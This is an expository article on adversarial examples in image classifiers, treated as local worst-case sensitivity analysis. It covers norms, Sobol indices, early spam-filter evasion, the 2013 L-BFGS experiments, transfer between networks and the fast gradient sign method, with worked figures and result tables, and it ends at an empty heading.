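# Adversarial Examples as Sensitivity Analysis of Machine Learning Models

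## What adversarial examples and sensitivity analysis are

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that the model gives a wrong answer even though the right answer has not changed. A typical example is a photograph that an image classifier puts in the wrong category after every pixel has shifted by an amount too small to see. Sensitivity analysis is the older and much broader study of how a mathematical model's output responds to changes in its inputs. Hydrologists, nuclear engineers and economists apply it to their simulations. Anyone searching for an adversarial example is working on a sensitivity problem, namely how far the output can move when the input moves only a little in the most damaging direction.

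### A classifier as a function

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories, or classes, by computing a function from numbers to numbers. For example, a classifier of handwritten digits can take a greyscale image, 28 pixels on each side, as a list of 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It outputs ten positive scores, one per digit, that add up to one, and its answer is the digit with the highest score. People often read the scores as probabilities, though they are not guaranteed to be accurate.

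The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the scores are. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the score for the correct class, so a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives about 2.3. Training adjusts the function's internal parameters to lower the average loss over many labelled inputs. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to raise the loss. To do this, attackers usually use the input gradient, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each component of the input. For the digit, it has 784 entries, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter.

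Whether a change counts as small depends on the norm, which is the rule for measuring the change's size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one component. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Brightening every pixel of the digit by 0.1 is a change of size 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm and 2.8 in the ℓ2 norm. Turning a single black pixel white has size 1 in both norms, so it is the larger of the two changes under ℓ∞ but the smaller under ℓ2. A researcher testing a model picks a norm and a maximum size, called the perturbation budget ε, and allows only changes (perturbations) up to that size.

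The budget approximates the requirement that a person still classify the input the same way. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, state the attacker's problem with two classifiers: the model, whose answer has to change, and an "oracle", here the human eye, whose answer has to stay the same. Nobody has a formula for the eye's answer, so they limit the norm of the perturbation instead. This limit is convenient but rough. A digit rotated by a few degrees can be far from the original in either norm and still be plainly the same digit, and a large budget might let an attacker turn one digit into another.

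The norm and budget are part of the threat model, which specifies what an attacker knows, can change and wants. Calling a model "robust" has no clear meaning without one. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Either may want any wrong answer or a particular one.

### Sensitivity analysis as engineers practise it

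*The Future of Sensitivity Analysis*, a 2021 position paper by Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues, defines the field broadly as the study of how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. These inputs, or "factors", can be things other than data, such as a flood model's soil parameters, its initial conditions or the modeller's own assumptions. The field has roots in early twentieth-century statistical design of experiments and took shape in the 1970s and 1980s, when computers became widely available for modelling. Analysts use it to find the few factors that matter, hold the others constant, and decide which quantities to measure better.

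The simplest method is to change one factor at a time around a chosen starting point. A small function shows what can go wrong:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 3x₁x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1.

At (0, 0), the output is 0. Moving x₁ to 0.5 raises the output to 0.5, but moving x₂ instead has no effect, because x₁ is still 0. The derivatives at (0, 0) are likewise 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. An analyst who stopped there would report x₂ as irrelevant and might delete it from the model. Yet at (0.5, 0.5) the derivatives are 2.5 and 1.5, so x₂ does matter. Local sensitivity analysis is often criticised for this, because it covers only the neighbourhood of one point.

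Global sensitivity analysis covers the whole range of inputs. Its best-known form is variance-based, and the mathematician Ilya Sobol' worked out the framework in the early 1990s. Let both inputs vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. The term x₁ then has variance 1/3, and the term 3x₁x₂ has variance 9 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1. The terms are uncorrelated, so the output has variance 4/3. A Sobol index is a share of that total:

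- x₁ alone accounts for (1/3) ÷ (4/3) = 25%;
- x₂ alone accounts for 0%;
- the interaction of x₁ and x₂ accounts for 75%.

So x₂ has no effect of its own but is involved in three quarters of the variation. Neither the derivative at the origin nor the index for x₂ alone could show this.

Some methods are intermediate between local and global sensitivity analysis. The Morris method, from 1991, measures the effects of small changes to one factor at a time at many base points, then summarises them over the input space. Razavi and colleagues warn that such results depend on the size of the perturbation, and that analysts generally overlook this dependence even though it can have a profound effect. Tests of machine-learning models also require choosing a perturbation size, which is written as ε.

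### The worst case near one point

For an input x with correct class y, the worst-case sensitivity within a budget is

max Loss(x + δ, y) over all perturbations δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

An attack approximates this maximum, so it is a local, worst-case sensitivity analysis. It is local because it tests only perturbations around one x, and worst-case because it keeps only the most damaging one. The result is a lower bound on the maximum. For example, a perturbation that raises the loss to 5 proves that the maximum is at least 5. A damaging perturbation may still exist after a failed search, since a better attack might have found one. Establishing an upper bound requires a proof, called a certificate.

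The small function can serve as a loss. Its value at (0.5, 0.5) is 1.25. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 lets each input move by up to 0.1 in either direction. The worst perturbation raises both inputs to 0.6, which increases the value by 0.43 to 1.68. The gradient alone predicts an increase of 0.40, and the remaining 0.03 comes from the interaction between the inputs. Changing one input at a time finds an increase of at most 0.25. Random perturbations, drawn uniformly within the budget, cancel out on average and have a typical (root-mean-square) effect of about 0.17. All of these figures measure the sensitivity of one function at one point, but the worst-case increase is about two and a half times the typical random effect. The gap can be far wider with the thousands of inputs in an image.

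Balda and colleagues explicitly treat adversarial perturbation as sensitivity analysis. They write that in signal processing, perturbation analysis and sensitivity analysis both mean calculating the error at a system's output from a known disturbance at its input. They approximate the network near x with a linear function built from its derivatives. Their attacker tries to push a margin below zero, whereas the attacker in the definition above tries to increase a loss. The margin is the score of the model's current answer minus the score of its closest rival. For a linear function, the best perturbation has an exact formula. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, it moves every input component by ε, in a direction set by the sign of that component's derivative. Using the training loss instead of the margin gives the fast gradient sign method.

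By the same reasoning, the smallest ε that can flip the linear approximation's prediction under an ℓ∞ budget is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute derivatives. If the margin is 0.3 and the absolute derivatives sum to 6, the attacker needs an ε of at least 0.05. The real network's prediction may flip at a smaller or larger ε, and Balda and colleagues acknowledge that some perturbations act mainly through higher-order terms, which a gradient doesn't capture.

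The kind of sensitivity to measure depends on where the perturbations come from. Sensor noise and dust on a lens are not chosen to cause errors, so the relevant measure is their average effect. A network can remain accurate under random noise and still fail under deliberately chosen perturbations. The worst case matters when somebody chooses the input and benefits from the error, or when a single failure would be intolerable, but it doesn't show how often failures would occur by chance. Global analysis ranks a model's inputs, which helps people who want to understand or simplify the model as a whole.

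Global analysis is also poorly suited to images. *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis* (Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) points out that the usual designs sample the whole input space, but features in machine learning depend on one another, so much of that space contains little or no training data. The problem is extreme for pixels, because an image drawn uniformly at random is almost certainly static. Sobol indices computed from such images would mostly describe how the classifier behaves on static.

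Robust accuracy, the usual summary in adversarial testing, gets around this. It is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack within the budget. The tester makes a local worst-case measurement at each of perhaps thousands of real inputs and then averages. The construction resembles the Morris method, with a maximum in place of the one-factor change and real data in place of a designed sample. (A worst case over the entire input range also exists, in the form of the Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on the ratio of output change to input change.)

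### What sensitivity analysts have written about machine learning

The two position papers that set out to connect sensitivity analysis with machine learning do not claim adversarial examples as sensitivity analysis, even though the mathematics is closely matched. In their section on machine learning, Razavi and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis for choosing input features, pruning redundant neurons and explaining a trained model to its users. They come closest to the subject when they discuss the robustness of decision boundaries, the surfaces in input space where a classifier's output changes, but they mainly mean robustness to assumptions about the distribution of the inputs and about the model. They never mention adversarial examples, and they cite Ian Goodfellow, a central figure in adversarial research, only for the 2016 textbook *Deep Learning*.

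Scholbeck and colleagues argue that interpreting a machine-learning model is sensitivity analysis, and that machine-learning researchers have reinvented some of its tools without giving credit. One example is the partial dependence plot, a graph of how a model's average prediction varies with one feature, which they trace to decompositions that statisticians have used since the 1940s. They also count saliency maps and counterfactual explanations as sensitivity analysis. A saliency map uses an input gradient to show how strongly a prediction responds to each pixel, and a counterfactual explanation is found by searching for the smallest change in the features that produces a desired prediction.

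That last definition is very nearly the definition of an adversarial example, except that in an adversarial example the correct decision must stay the same. A counterfactual might show a rejected loan applicant that a higher income would have led to approval, and approval may well be the correct decision at that income. Scholbeck and colleagues do not draw the comparison or discuss adversarial examples. The link therefore rests on the mathematics, and on authors such as Balda and colleagues who came to it from signal processing. Judging by these papers, it does not seem to reflect much exchange between the two communities.

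### Evasion before deep learning

People were evading classifiers for money well before anyone perturbed a photograph to fool one. Naive Bayes, the standard spam filter of the early 2000s, in effect adds up a weight for each word in an email and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Spammers learned to pad their emails with innocent words. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this as a game in which the spammer looks for the smallest set of changes that brings the total under the threshold, rather than the greatest damage within a limit, as in the budget problem. On a corpus containing 481 spam emails, the original filter missed 94 when nobody interfered and all 481 once the spammer could add up to 20 words to each email. A second filter, built to anticipate the spammer's best strategy, missed 93. However, both players knew each other's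 payoffs, and the spammer knew the original filter in full, which Dalvi and colleagues concede is unlikely in practice.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, removed that assumption. In their early black-box threat model, the attacker can only send messages to a test account and see which ones the filter blocks. The attacker tries to minimize a weighted sum of the absolute changes to the features. Lowd and Meek proved that, against a linear classifier with continuous features, the smallest evasion by this measure changes only one feature, the one whose classifier weight is largest relative to its weight in the sum. An ℓ∞ constraint instead limits only the largest change, so the attacker can change every feature at once. They then trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and gave the attacker a list of 23,000 English words to add or remove. The median disguise took 23 word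 changes against naive Bayes and 10 against a maximum entropy model, which is also a linear classifier. The attacks took a median of 261,000 and 119,000 queries respectively, excluding the 16% and 28% of runs in which the attacker never found a usable starting point.

Both papers dealt with linear classifiers, and for some years many researchers hoped that non-linear ones would resist attack. In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could also evade a support vector machine or a small neural network by following its gradient, and they tested the method on detectors of malicious PDF files.

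## The first experiments on image networks, 2013

The name "adversarial examples" came from researchers working on image recognition rather than on spam or malware. Christian Szegedy, a Google researcher, recalls in an undated Scale AI interview (*Christian Szegedy*) that he found the effect in 2011 and set it aside for almost two years. Wojciech Zaremba then suggested combining it with other curiosities about neural networks, and Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) published the result as *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. The first part of the paper argues that single units inside a network carry no more meaning than random combinations of units. ICLR (2024), a leading machine-learning conference, cited the second part, on "blind spots", when it made the paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, object to dating the whole field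 from this work because, in their view, the deep-learning researchers were rediscovering things that security researchers already knew.

Deep-learning researchers were surprised when a rarely stated assumption failed. The assumption was that a network that classifies a photograph correctly should also classify every nearly identical image correctly, since a tiny change to the pixels does not normally change what the photograph shows. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by looking for exceptions.

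### Searching for the smallest perturbation

Take an image x with m pixel values between 0 and 1, and a target label l that differs from the network's current answer f(x). Szegedy and colleagues wanted the perturbation r that solves this problem:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

The last condition keeps every pixel between black and white, so the result is still an image. Like Dalvi and colleagues' spammer, the attacker looks for the smallest change that works.

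The condition f(x + r) = l is awkward for an optimiser because it either holds or fails, with no slope to follow in between. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty:

minimise c‖r‖ + Loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

The loss now measures how far the network is from answering l, so the attacker lowers it. The constant c sets how much the perturbation's length adds to the total being minimised. Suppose that one perturbation of a digit has length 2 and brings the loss down to 0.3, while another has length 0.5 and leaves it at 4. With c = 1 the totals are 2.3 and 4.5, so the attacker gets the longer perturbation. With c = 10 they are 20.3 and 9, so the attacker gets the shorter one, which fails because a loss of 4 means a score of about 0.02 for the target, too low to be the highest of ten. The attacker has to try several values of c and keep the one that gives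 the shortest successful perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues write that they searched for the "minimum" c, which looks like a slip, since a tiny c hardly penalises length. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) restates the method as a search for the c that yields the closest adversarial example, with the distance squared.

For each c, they ran box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients and keeps every variable within its range. This white-box attack would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped). A neural network's loss generally isn't, so the search can return a longer perturbation than necessary, and the distances in the paper are upper limits on the true minimum.

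### Results on photographs and digits

Szegedy and colleagues report that they found adversarial examples for every sample, on every network they studied. One network was AlexNet, which had set the standard for classifying the photographs in the ImageNet collection. They picked photographs at random and altered them so that AlexNet labelled them all "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel, was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. They also studied QuocNet, a network with about a billion parameters that had learned from some 10 million unlabelled YouTube images. A car detector added on top of QuocNet stopped recognising cars after similarly faint changes.

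The measurements are more systematic for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. For six small networks, Szegedy and colleagues give the average distortion needed to bring accuracy on the training images down to zero. It ranged from 0.058 to 0.14. (Multiplying by 28, the square root of 784, converts these figures to ℓ2 lengths of about 1.6 to 3.9.)

Three of the six were linear classifiers that differed only in weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. The one with the weakest penalty got 7.4% of test digits wrong, and producing an adversarial example for it took a distortion of 0.062. The strongest penalty raised the distortion to 0.14 but also raised the test error to 20%. Two networks with two hidden layers each had test errors of about 1.6% and needed distortions of 0.058 and 0.065. Compared with the weakest-penalty linear classifier, they made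 less than a quarter as many mistakes on ordinary test digits, but the distortion needed was almost the same. The sixth, which put a classifier on top of an autoencoder (a network trained to reconstruct its input), needed a somewhat larger distortion of 0.086 and had a test error of 1.9%.

### Why random noise missed the problem

Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise to some digits with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the whole range from black to white. The digits became barely readable, but accuracy was still 51%, compared with about 10% for guessing. Adversarial perturbations about a sixteenth as large as the noise reduced accuracy to zero.

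A single flat boundary is enough to produce a large gap of this kind. Suppose a digit lies at an ℓ2 distance of 1.68 from the nearest point with a different label, which corresponds to a distortion of 0.06. An adversarial perturbation moves the digit straight towards the boundary. Gaussian noise spreads over 784 directions, and its component towards the boundary is a random number with the same standard deviation as the noise in one pixel. If that standard deviation is 0.1, crossing the boundary takes a draw almost 17 standard deviations from the mean, which in practice never happens. If it is 1, crossing takes a draw only 1.68 standard deviations from the mean and happens about 5% of the time, even though the noise has a total length of about 28. The actual error rate was 49%, presumably in part because a digit can be mistaken for any of nine other classes and some digits lie much closer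 to a boundary than the average.

In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved that the random noise a linear classifier can withstand exceeds the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the number of input components. They offered this general result as an explanation of the contrast between random and adversarial perturbations seen in 2013. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the comparison to non-linear classifiers and concludes that even points very close to a decision boundary can be robust to random noise.

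A tester who adds noise to an image and sees no errors has therefore learned very little about the worst case. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, worked out how little. If a flat boundary passes at distance ε from an image with n components, and the noise comes uniformly from a ball of radius δ around the image, the chance that one draw crosses the boundary is at most

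½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For n = 3,072 and noise up to ten times the length of the smallest attack, this comes to about one in ten million.

They also tested real networks, starting with ones trained to tell apart two classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs with 3,072 components each. A gradient attack typically fooled these networks on 90% of test images. For each vulnerable image, they drew 2,000 random perturbations. At least one draw succeeded on 0.17% of these images with noise up to twice the length of the attack, on 2.6% with noise up to five times the length, and on 41% with noise up to ten times the length. The last figure is far more than the formula allows, so either the boundaries are far from flat at that distance or the attack had missed closer adversarial examples. Two ImageNet networks, with about 150,000 input components, fit the theory better. The attack fooled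 them on 94% and 97% of images, and noise ten times as long succeeded on only 2.5% and 1.4% of the vulnerable ones. Random testing can find errors if the noise is large enough, but it is a poor way to find the small perturbations that an attacker would use.

### Transfer between networks

Adversarial examples are a greater threat if an attacker can make them without the target network's gradients. Szegedy and colleagues tested whether this is possible by feeding adversarial examples made on one MNIST network to the others. They describe the share that transferred as "relatively large", and some of the figures support this. Perturbations made on the linear classifier with the strongest weight decay caused errors on 48% and 47% of images in the two networks with hidden layers, which made no errors on the unaltered versions. Those perturbations were the largest in the experiment, at 0.14, but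 size can't be the whole reason, because Gaussian noise of 0.3 caused errors on only 5% and 4%.

Other pairs of networks showed hardly any transfer. Perturbations made on the linear classifier with the weakest weight decay produced error rates of 2% and 3.9% in the same two networks. In the linear classifier with intermediate weight decay, they produced an error rate of 11.7%, compared with 10% on unaltered images.

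In a second experiment, Szegedy and colleagues tested whether transfer depends on shared training data. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half and trained networks A and B on the first half and C on the second. A and C had the same design, with two hidden layers of 100 units, while B had layers of 123 and 456. Each network misclassified about 2% of unaltered test images. This time they attacked test images, with an average distortion of about 0.06, and then scaled the same perturbations up to 0.1.

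| Perturbations made on | Tested on | Training data | Errors at about 0.06 | Errors at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | same half | 26.2% | 98% |
| B | A | same half | 6.25% | 96% |
| A | C | different halves | 5.9% | 43% |
| B | C | different halves | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | A | different halves | 8.2% | 27% |
| C | B | different halves | 8.2% | 50% |
| Gaussian noise | A, B and C | none | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

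Transfer between the halves is weak at the original size. C misclassifies only 5.9% of the adversarial examples made on A, though this is more than double the error rate that noise of the same size causes. The rates become high only when the perturbations are enlarged. The paper calls this a 40% enlargement, but going from 0.06 to 0.1 is an increase of about two thirds. The error rate probably jumps because a minimal perturbation stops just past the first network's boundary. If the second network's boundary lies a little further in roughly the same direction, a larger perturbation crosses both. Noise of size 0.1 had almost no effect, so the direction must matter.

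All of these networks were small, and none was convolutional. Image recognition then relied on convolutional networks such as AlexNet, but the paper reports no transfer figures for AlexNet or QuocNet. Biggio and Roli add that researchers had shown attacks transferring between learning algorithms before anyone tried it with deep networks.

### Rare but dense

Szegedy and colleagues offered a possible explanation for how a network can classify nearly every test image correctly when each one has a misclassified image very close to it. They guessed that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" that have extremely low probability but are dense, like the rational numbers. There is a rational number as close as you like to any point on the number line, but a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being rational. Similarly, ordinary test images would almost never fall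 into a pocket, although every one of them would have a pocket nearby. They admitted that they had no deep understanding of how often adversarial examples appear.

The comparison with the rational numbers fails if taken literally. A network's scores vary continuously with the pixels, so if the correct class scores strictly highest at some image, it also does so throughout a small region around that image, and that region contains no adversarial examples. Likewise, an image that the network clearly misclassifies is surrounded by a region of misclassified images with a volume above zero, whereas the rationals have total length zero. The experiments support a looser claim, that there are errors within a short but measurable distance of every image tried. The flat boundary in the noise calculation has this property without any pockets, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, from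 the following year, rejects the idea of pockets altogether.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi raised some of these doubts early on, when he presented the paper to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014. He later posted his slides as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*. An audience member pointed out that a classifier could be wrong on a dense set of images without affecting its average error. Shalizi agreed, but suggested that it would be hard to prove such a set existed. He was also unpersuaded by the paper's layer-by-layer limits on how much a network can amplify a change, because they describe the network's behavior across all inputs, not near a particular image. Another listener, David Choi, wondered whether the effect was typical of very high-dimensional spaces, where most of a region's volume lies close to its surface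 and most points are therefore near some boundary.

Shalizi suggested that the networks were doing exactly what their designers had asked for. Training rewards correct answers on a finite set of images and ignores the big gaps around each one. If so, the obvious remedy is to add adversarial examples to the training set, which Szegedy and colleagues had tried. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, constantly replaced some with new ones, and mixed them into the training data of a small MNIST network. Its test error on ordinary digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during training. The error improved only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) calls the procedure impractical at the time because every round of training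 required a new set of computationally intensive searches. Shalizi asked whether such training might just move the adversarial examples somewhere else, but Szegedy and colleagues gave no results for a new attack on the retrained network.

Popular accounts treated the discovery as a defect of deep learning. *Does Deep Learning Have Deep Flaws?* (2014), on the data-science news site KDnuggets, responded to the argument that adversarial examples are improbable by noting that they could still occur, and imagined such blind spots in security devices and banking systems. A later post on the same site, *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, accepted that they are very unlikely to arise naturally but denied that deep networks are especially prone to them, because its author's group had found them for every model they tested, including nearest neighbour, which copies the label of the most similar training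 example. Shalizi had urged someone to try the attack on a support vector machine, apparently unaware that Biggio and colleagues had done so the year before. In the 2013 paper itself, linear classifiers with no hidden layers had also failed.

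## The 2014 paper and its linear explanation

Early explanations attributed the 2013 results to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, perhaps made worse by overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its training data. In December 2014, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, all at Google, argued instead in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave too much like linear functions. This idea led them to an attack that needed much less computation, which made it practical to train networks on adversarial examples. The attack is still in use, but the paper's experiments support the linear explanation less firmly than stated in the abstract.

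### How small changes add up

A linear classifier scores an input by multiplying each component by a weight and adding up the products: w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Adding a perturbation η to the input changes the score by w·η. Suppose that no component of η may be larger than ε. Each product wᵢηᵢ is then at most ε|wᵢ|, and it reaches this value when ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. The products don't interfere with one another, so the attacker can maximise them all at once by choosing η = ε sign(w). The score rises by

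ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the mean absolute weight. The size of the perturbation in the ℓ∞ norm is ε however many inputs there are, but its effect on the score grows in proportion to n.

For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, weights that are all of size 0.1, and ε = 0.25, a perturbation chosen to match the signs of the weights shifts the score by 0.25 × 0.1 × 784 = 19.6. Random noise that adds either 0.25 or −0.25 to each pixel also moves the score by 0.025 per pixel, but some pixels push it up and others push it down. The total has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.025 × √784 = 0.7. Both perturbations change every pixel by the same amount, but the chosen one has 28 times the typical effect.

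If all the weights have equal size, this ratio is √n, which is nearly 390 for an ImageNet photograph with about 150,000 components. The ratio is smaller if a few large weights dominate.

Goodfellow and colleagues compare the effect to "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent picture. The classifier responds to whatever aligns with its weights, even if other things in the image are far more prominent. Fawzi and colleagues later constructed an example to illustrate this. Each image contains one bright line, vertical in the first class and horizontal in the second. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in the first class and darker by a in the second. A person would tell the classes apart by the line, but a linear classifier that adds up the pixels gets every image right from the brightness alone. An attacker can therefore flip its answer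 by darkening each pixel of a vertical-line image by slightly more than a, which leaves the line as visible as before. Fawzi and colleagues draw a somewhat different lesson, that the classifier is too inflexible for the task. A quadratic classifier can detect the line's orientation and is much harder to fool.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that deep networks, though nonlinear, are linear enough for the same attack to work. Designers build these networks from nearly linear parts because such parts are easier to train. A rectified linear unit passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A maxout unit returns the largest of several linear functions. Researchers tune even the S-shaped sigmoid units in older networks to operate mostly in the nearly straight middle of the curve.

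To attack such a network, replace the loss J with its linear approximation around the image x:

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η·∇ₓJ(θ, x, y).

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, y for the correct label and ∇ₓJ for the input gradient. The first term doesn't depend on η. The second is a linear score like w·η, with the gradient in place of the weights, so it has the same solution:

η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

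In the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss, and uses backpropagation to find how the loss depends on each pixel. (Backpropagation applies the chain rule backwards from the output, and every training program already includes it.) The attacker then moves each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Practical versions also clip the result. Inkawhich's (2018) PyTorch tutorial, *Adversarial Example Generation*, keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, so part of the perturbation is lost on MNIST, where black pixels can't get any darker.

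FGSM needs one gradient, whereas the 2013 attack needed a series of full optimisations. Even computing one gradient is now a bottleneck for people who generate adversarial examples in bulk. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026), Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues instead predict the gradient from the network's internal values on the forward pass. They report 532% more throughput than FGSM while keeping much of its success rate.

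### An exact case: 3s and 7s

FGSM is an approximation for a deep network but exact for logistic regression, which turns a linear score s = w·x + b into a probability between 0 and 1. With labels y = 1 and y = −1, its loss is

log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))).

The loss is curved, but it depends on the image only through the score, and it always rises as y times the score falls. The perturbation that lowers this product the most therefore also raises the loss the most. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, that perturbation is −yε sign(w), which is exactly what FGSM computes.

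Karpathy works through a small version by hand in *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* (2015). His classifier takes ten numbers as input, with weights of 1 or −1, and gives one example a score of −3, or a probability of about 5%. Moving each number by 0.5 in the direction of its weight's sign adds 5 to the score, bringing it to 2 and the probability to 88%.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the digits. With FGSM at ε = 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%. They remark that the perturbation looks unrelated to the difference between a 3 and a 7. Tanay and Griffin (2016) disagree in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They think the weights look like the average 3 minus the average 7, and they find the perturbation plainly visible on the digits. If they are right,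 the attack partly erases one digit and draws in the other, so it would be a poor model for the invisible changes that fool large networks.

### The panda and the test results

The paper's best-known example starts with a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a large network trained on ImageNet, classifies it correctly with 57.7% confidence. The FGSM perturbation looks like coloured static, and GoogLeNet classifies it on its own as "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. Adding the perturbation to the photograph with ε = 0.007 changes the label to "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though the photograph looks the same to a person.

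Goodfellow and colleagues chose 0.007 to match the smallest brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image file, after conversion to GoogLeNet's input scale. The step would be 1/255, or about 0.004, on a scale from 0 to 1, so GoogLeNet's input scale is presumably about twice as wide. They reason that a camera or file format discards anything smaller than one step, so a sensible classifier shouldn't respond to it. Goodfellow later explained on KDnuggets that the perturbation changes the 32-bit numbers fed to the network but not the 8-bit image. An attacker who had to upload an ordinary image file would therefore lose the perturbation to rounding. The panda is a striking measurement of GoogLeNet's sensitivity, but it isn't a usable attack. It is also a single image, and the paper gives no error rate for ImageNet.

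The error rates come from smaller models and, on MNIST, much larger perturbations:

| Model | Data | ε | Error under attack | Mean confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Average of twelve maxout networks | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | – |
| Multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | – |
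| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

(Softmax regression extends logistic regression to more than two classes. The CIFAR-10 images had a standard deviation of about 0.5 after preprocessing, so ε = 0.1 is a fifth of that.)

A budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by pointing out that MNIST digits are almost pure black and white. After the attack, ink is still at 0.75 or above and background at 0.25 or below, and people can easily read the digits. But the perturbation is very large in the ℓ2 norm. Moving all 784 pixels by 0.25 gives a length of 7, the size that Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, lists as typical. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, shows a 4 and a 9 that are only 2.83 apart in the same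 norm, and takes this as a reason to avoid it. In the ℓ∞ norm, the closest pair of different digits that he lists are 0.76 apart, because turning one digit into another means changing some pixels almost completely, which a budget of 0.25 does not allow.

The results depend heavily on the size of ε. Inkawhich ran FGSM on a small convolutional network that classified 99.1% of MNIST test digits correctly. Accuracy fell to 96.1% at ε = 0.05, 87.4% at 0.1, 48.6% at 0.2 and 27.2% at 0.25. The attack therefore works on an independently built network, but has little effect at 0.05. The slower attack of 2013 had reduced other small MNIST networks to zero accuracy on training images with an average distortion of about 0.06. The comparison is loose, because the networks differ and because FGSM spreads its change evenly over all pixels, which is inefficient by the root-mean-square measure used in 2013.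 Still, it suggests that taking a single step to save computation often requires a larger change to the image.

### Models that might have resisted

If linear behaviour is the problem, a strongly non-linear model should resist adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, which compares an image with a stored template for each class. The score is highest when the image matches the template and falls off exponentially with the squared distance. The scores don't have to add up to one, so an image unlike any of the templates gets a low score for every class. FGSM still caused errors on 55.4% of digits, but the average confidence in the wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits.

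Goodfellow and colleagues call RBF networks "naturally immune" because they lose confidence when they are fooled. The term is too generous, since the networks still misclassify more than half of the adversarial examples. Low confidence helps if the system can hand the image to a person, but as Goodfellow points out on KDnuggets, a spammer still gains if the filter refuses to classify his messages. RBF networks also generalise poorly, because a template doesn't match a digit that is shifted or slanted. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deeper models out of similar quadratic units, but every one that was non-linear enough to resist the attack had a high error rate on its training data. They concluded that there is a tension between making models easy to train and making them resistant to perturbed inputs.

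Averaging the outputs of twelve maxout networks, each trained from a different random starting point, did not help either. The ensemble's error rate was 91.1% on FGSM examples aimed at the whole ensemble and 87.9% on examples aimed at a single member. If each network had its own weaknesses, averaging should have cancelled them out.

Goodfellow and his coauthors also tested whether a generative model would resist attack, using the multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine. A generative model learns what digits look like as well as how to label them, so one might expect it to be less confident about attacked digits. The machine misclassified 0.88% of ordinary test digits and 97.5% of attacked ones. The researchers acknowledge that some other generative model might do better. In his 2016 lecture, Goodfellow said there was reason to doubt this, because two models can describe the overall distribution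 of images almost equally well and still divide it into classes very differently, and training a model to fit the images does little to favor the right division.

### Rubbish-class inputs

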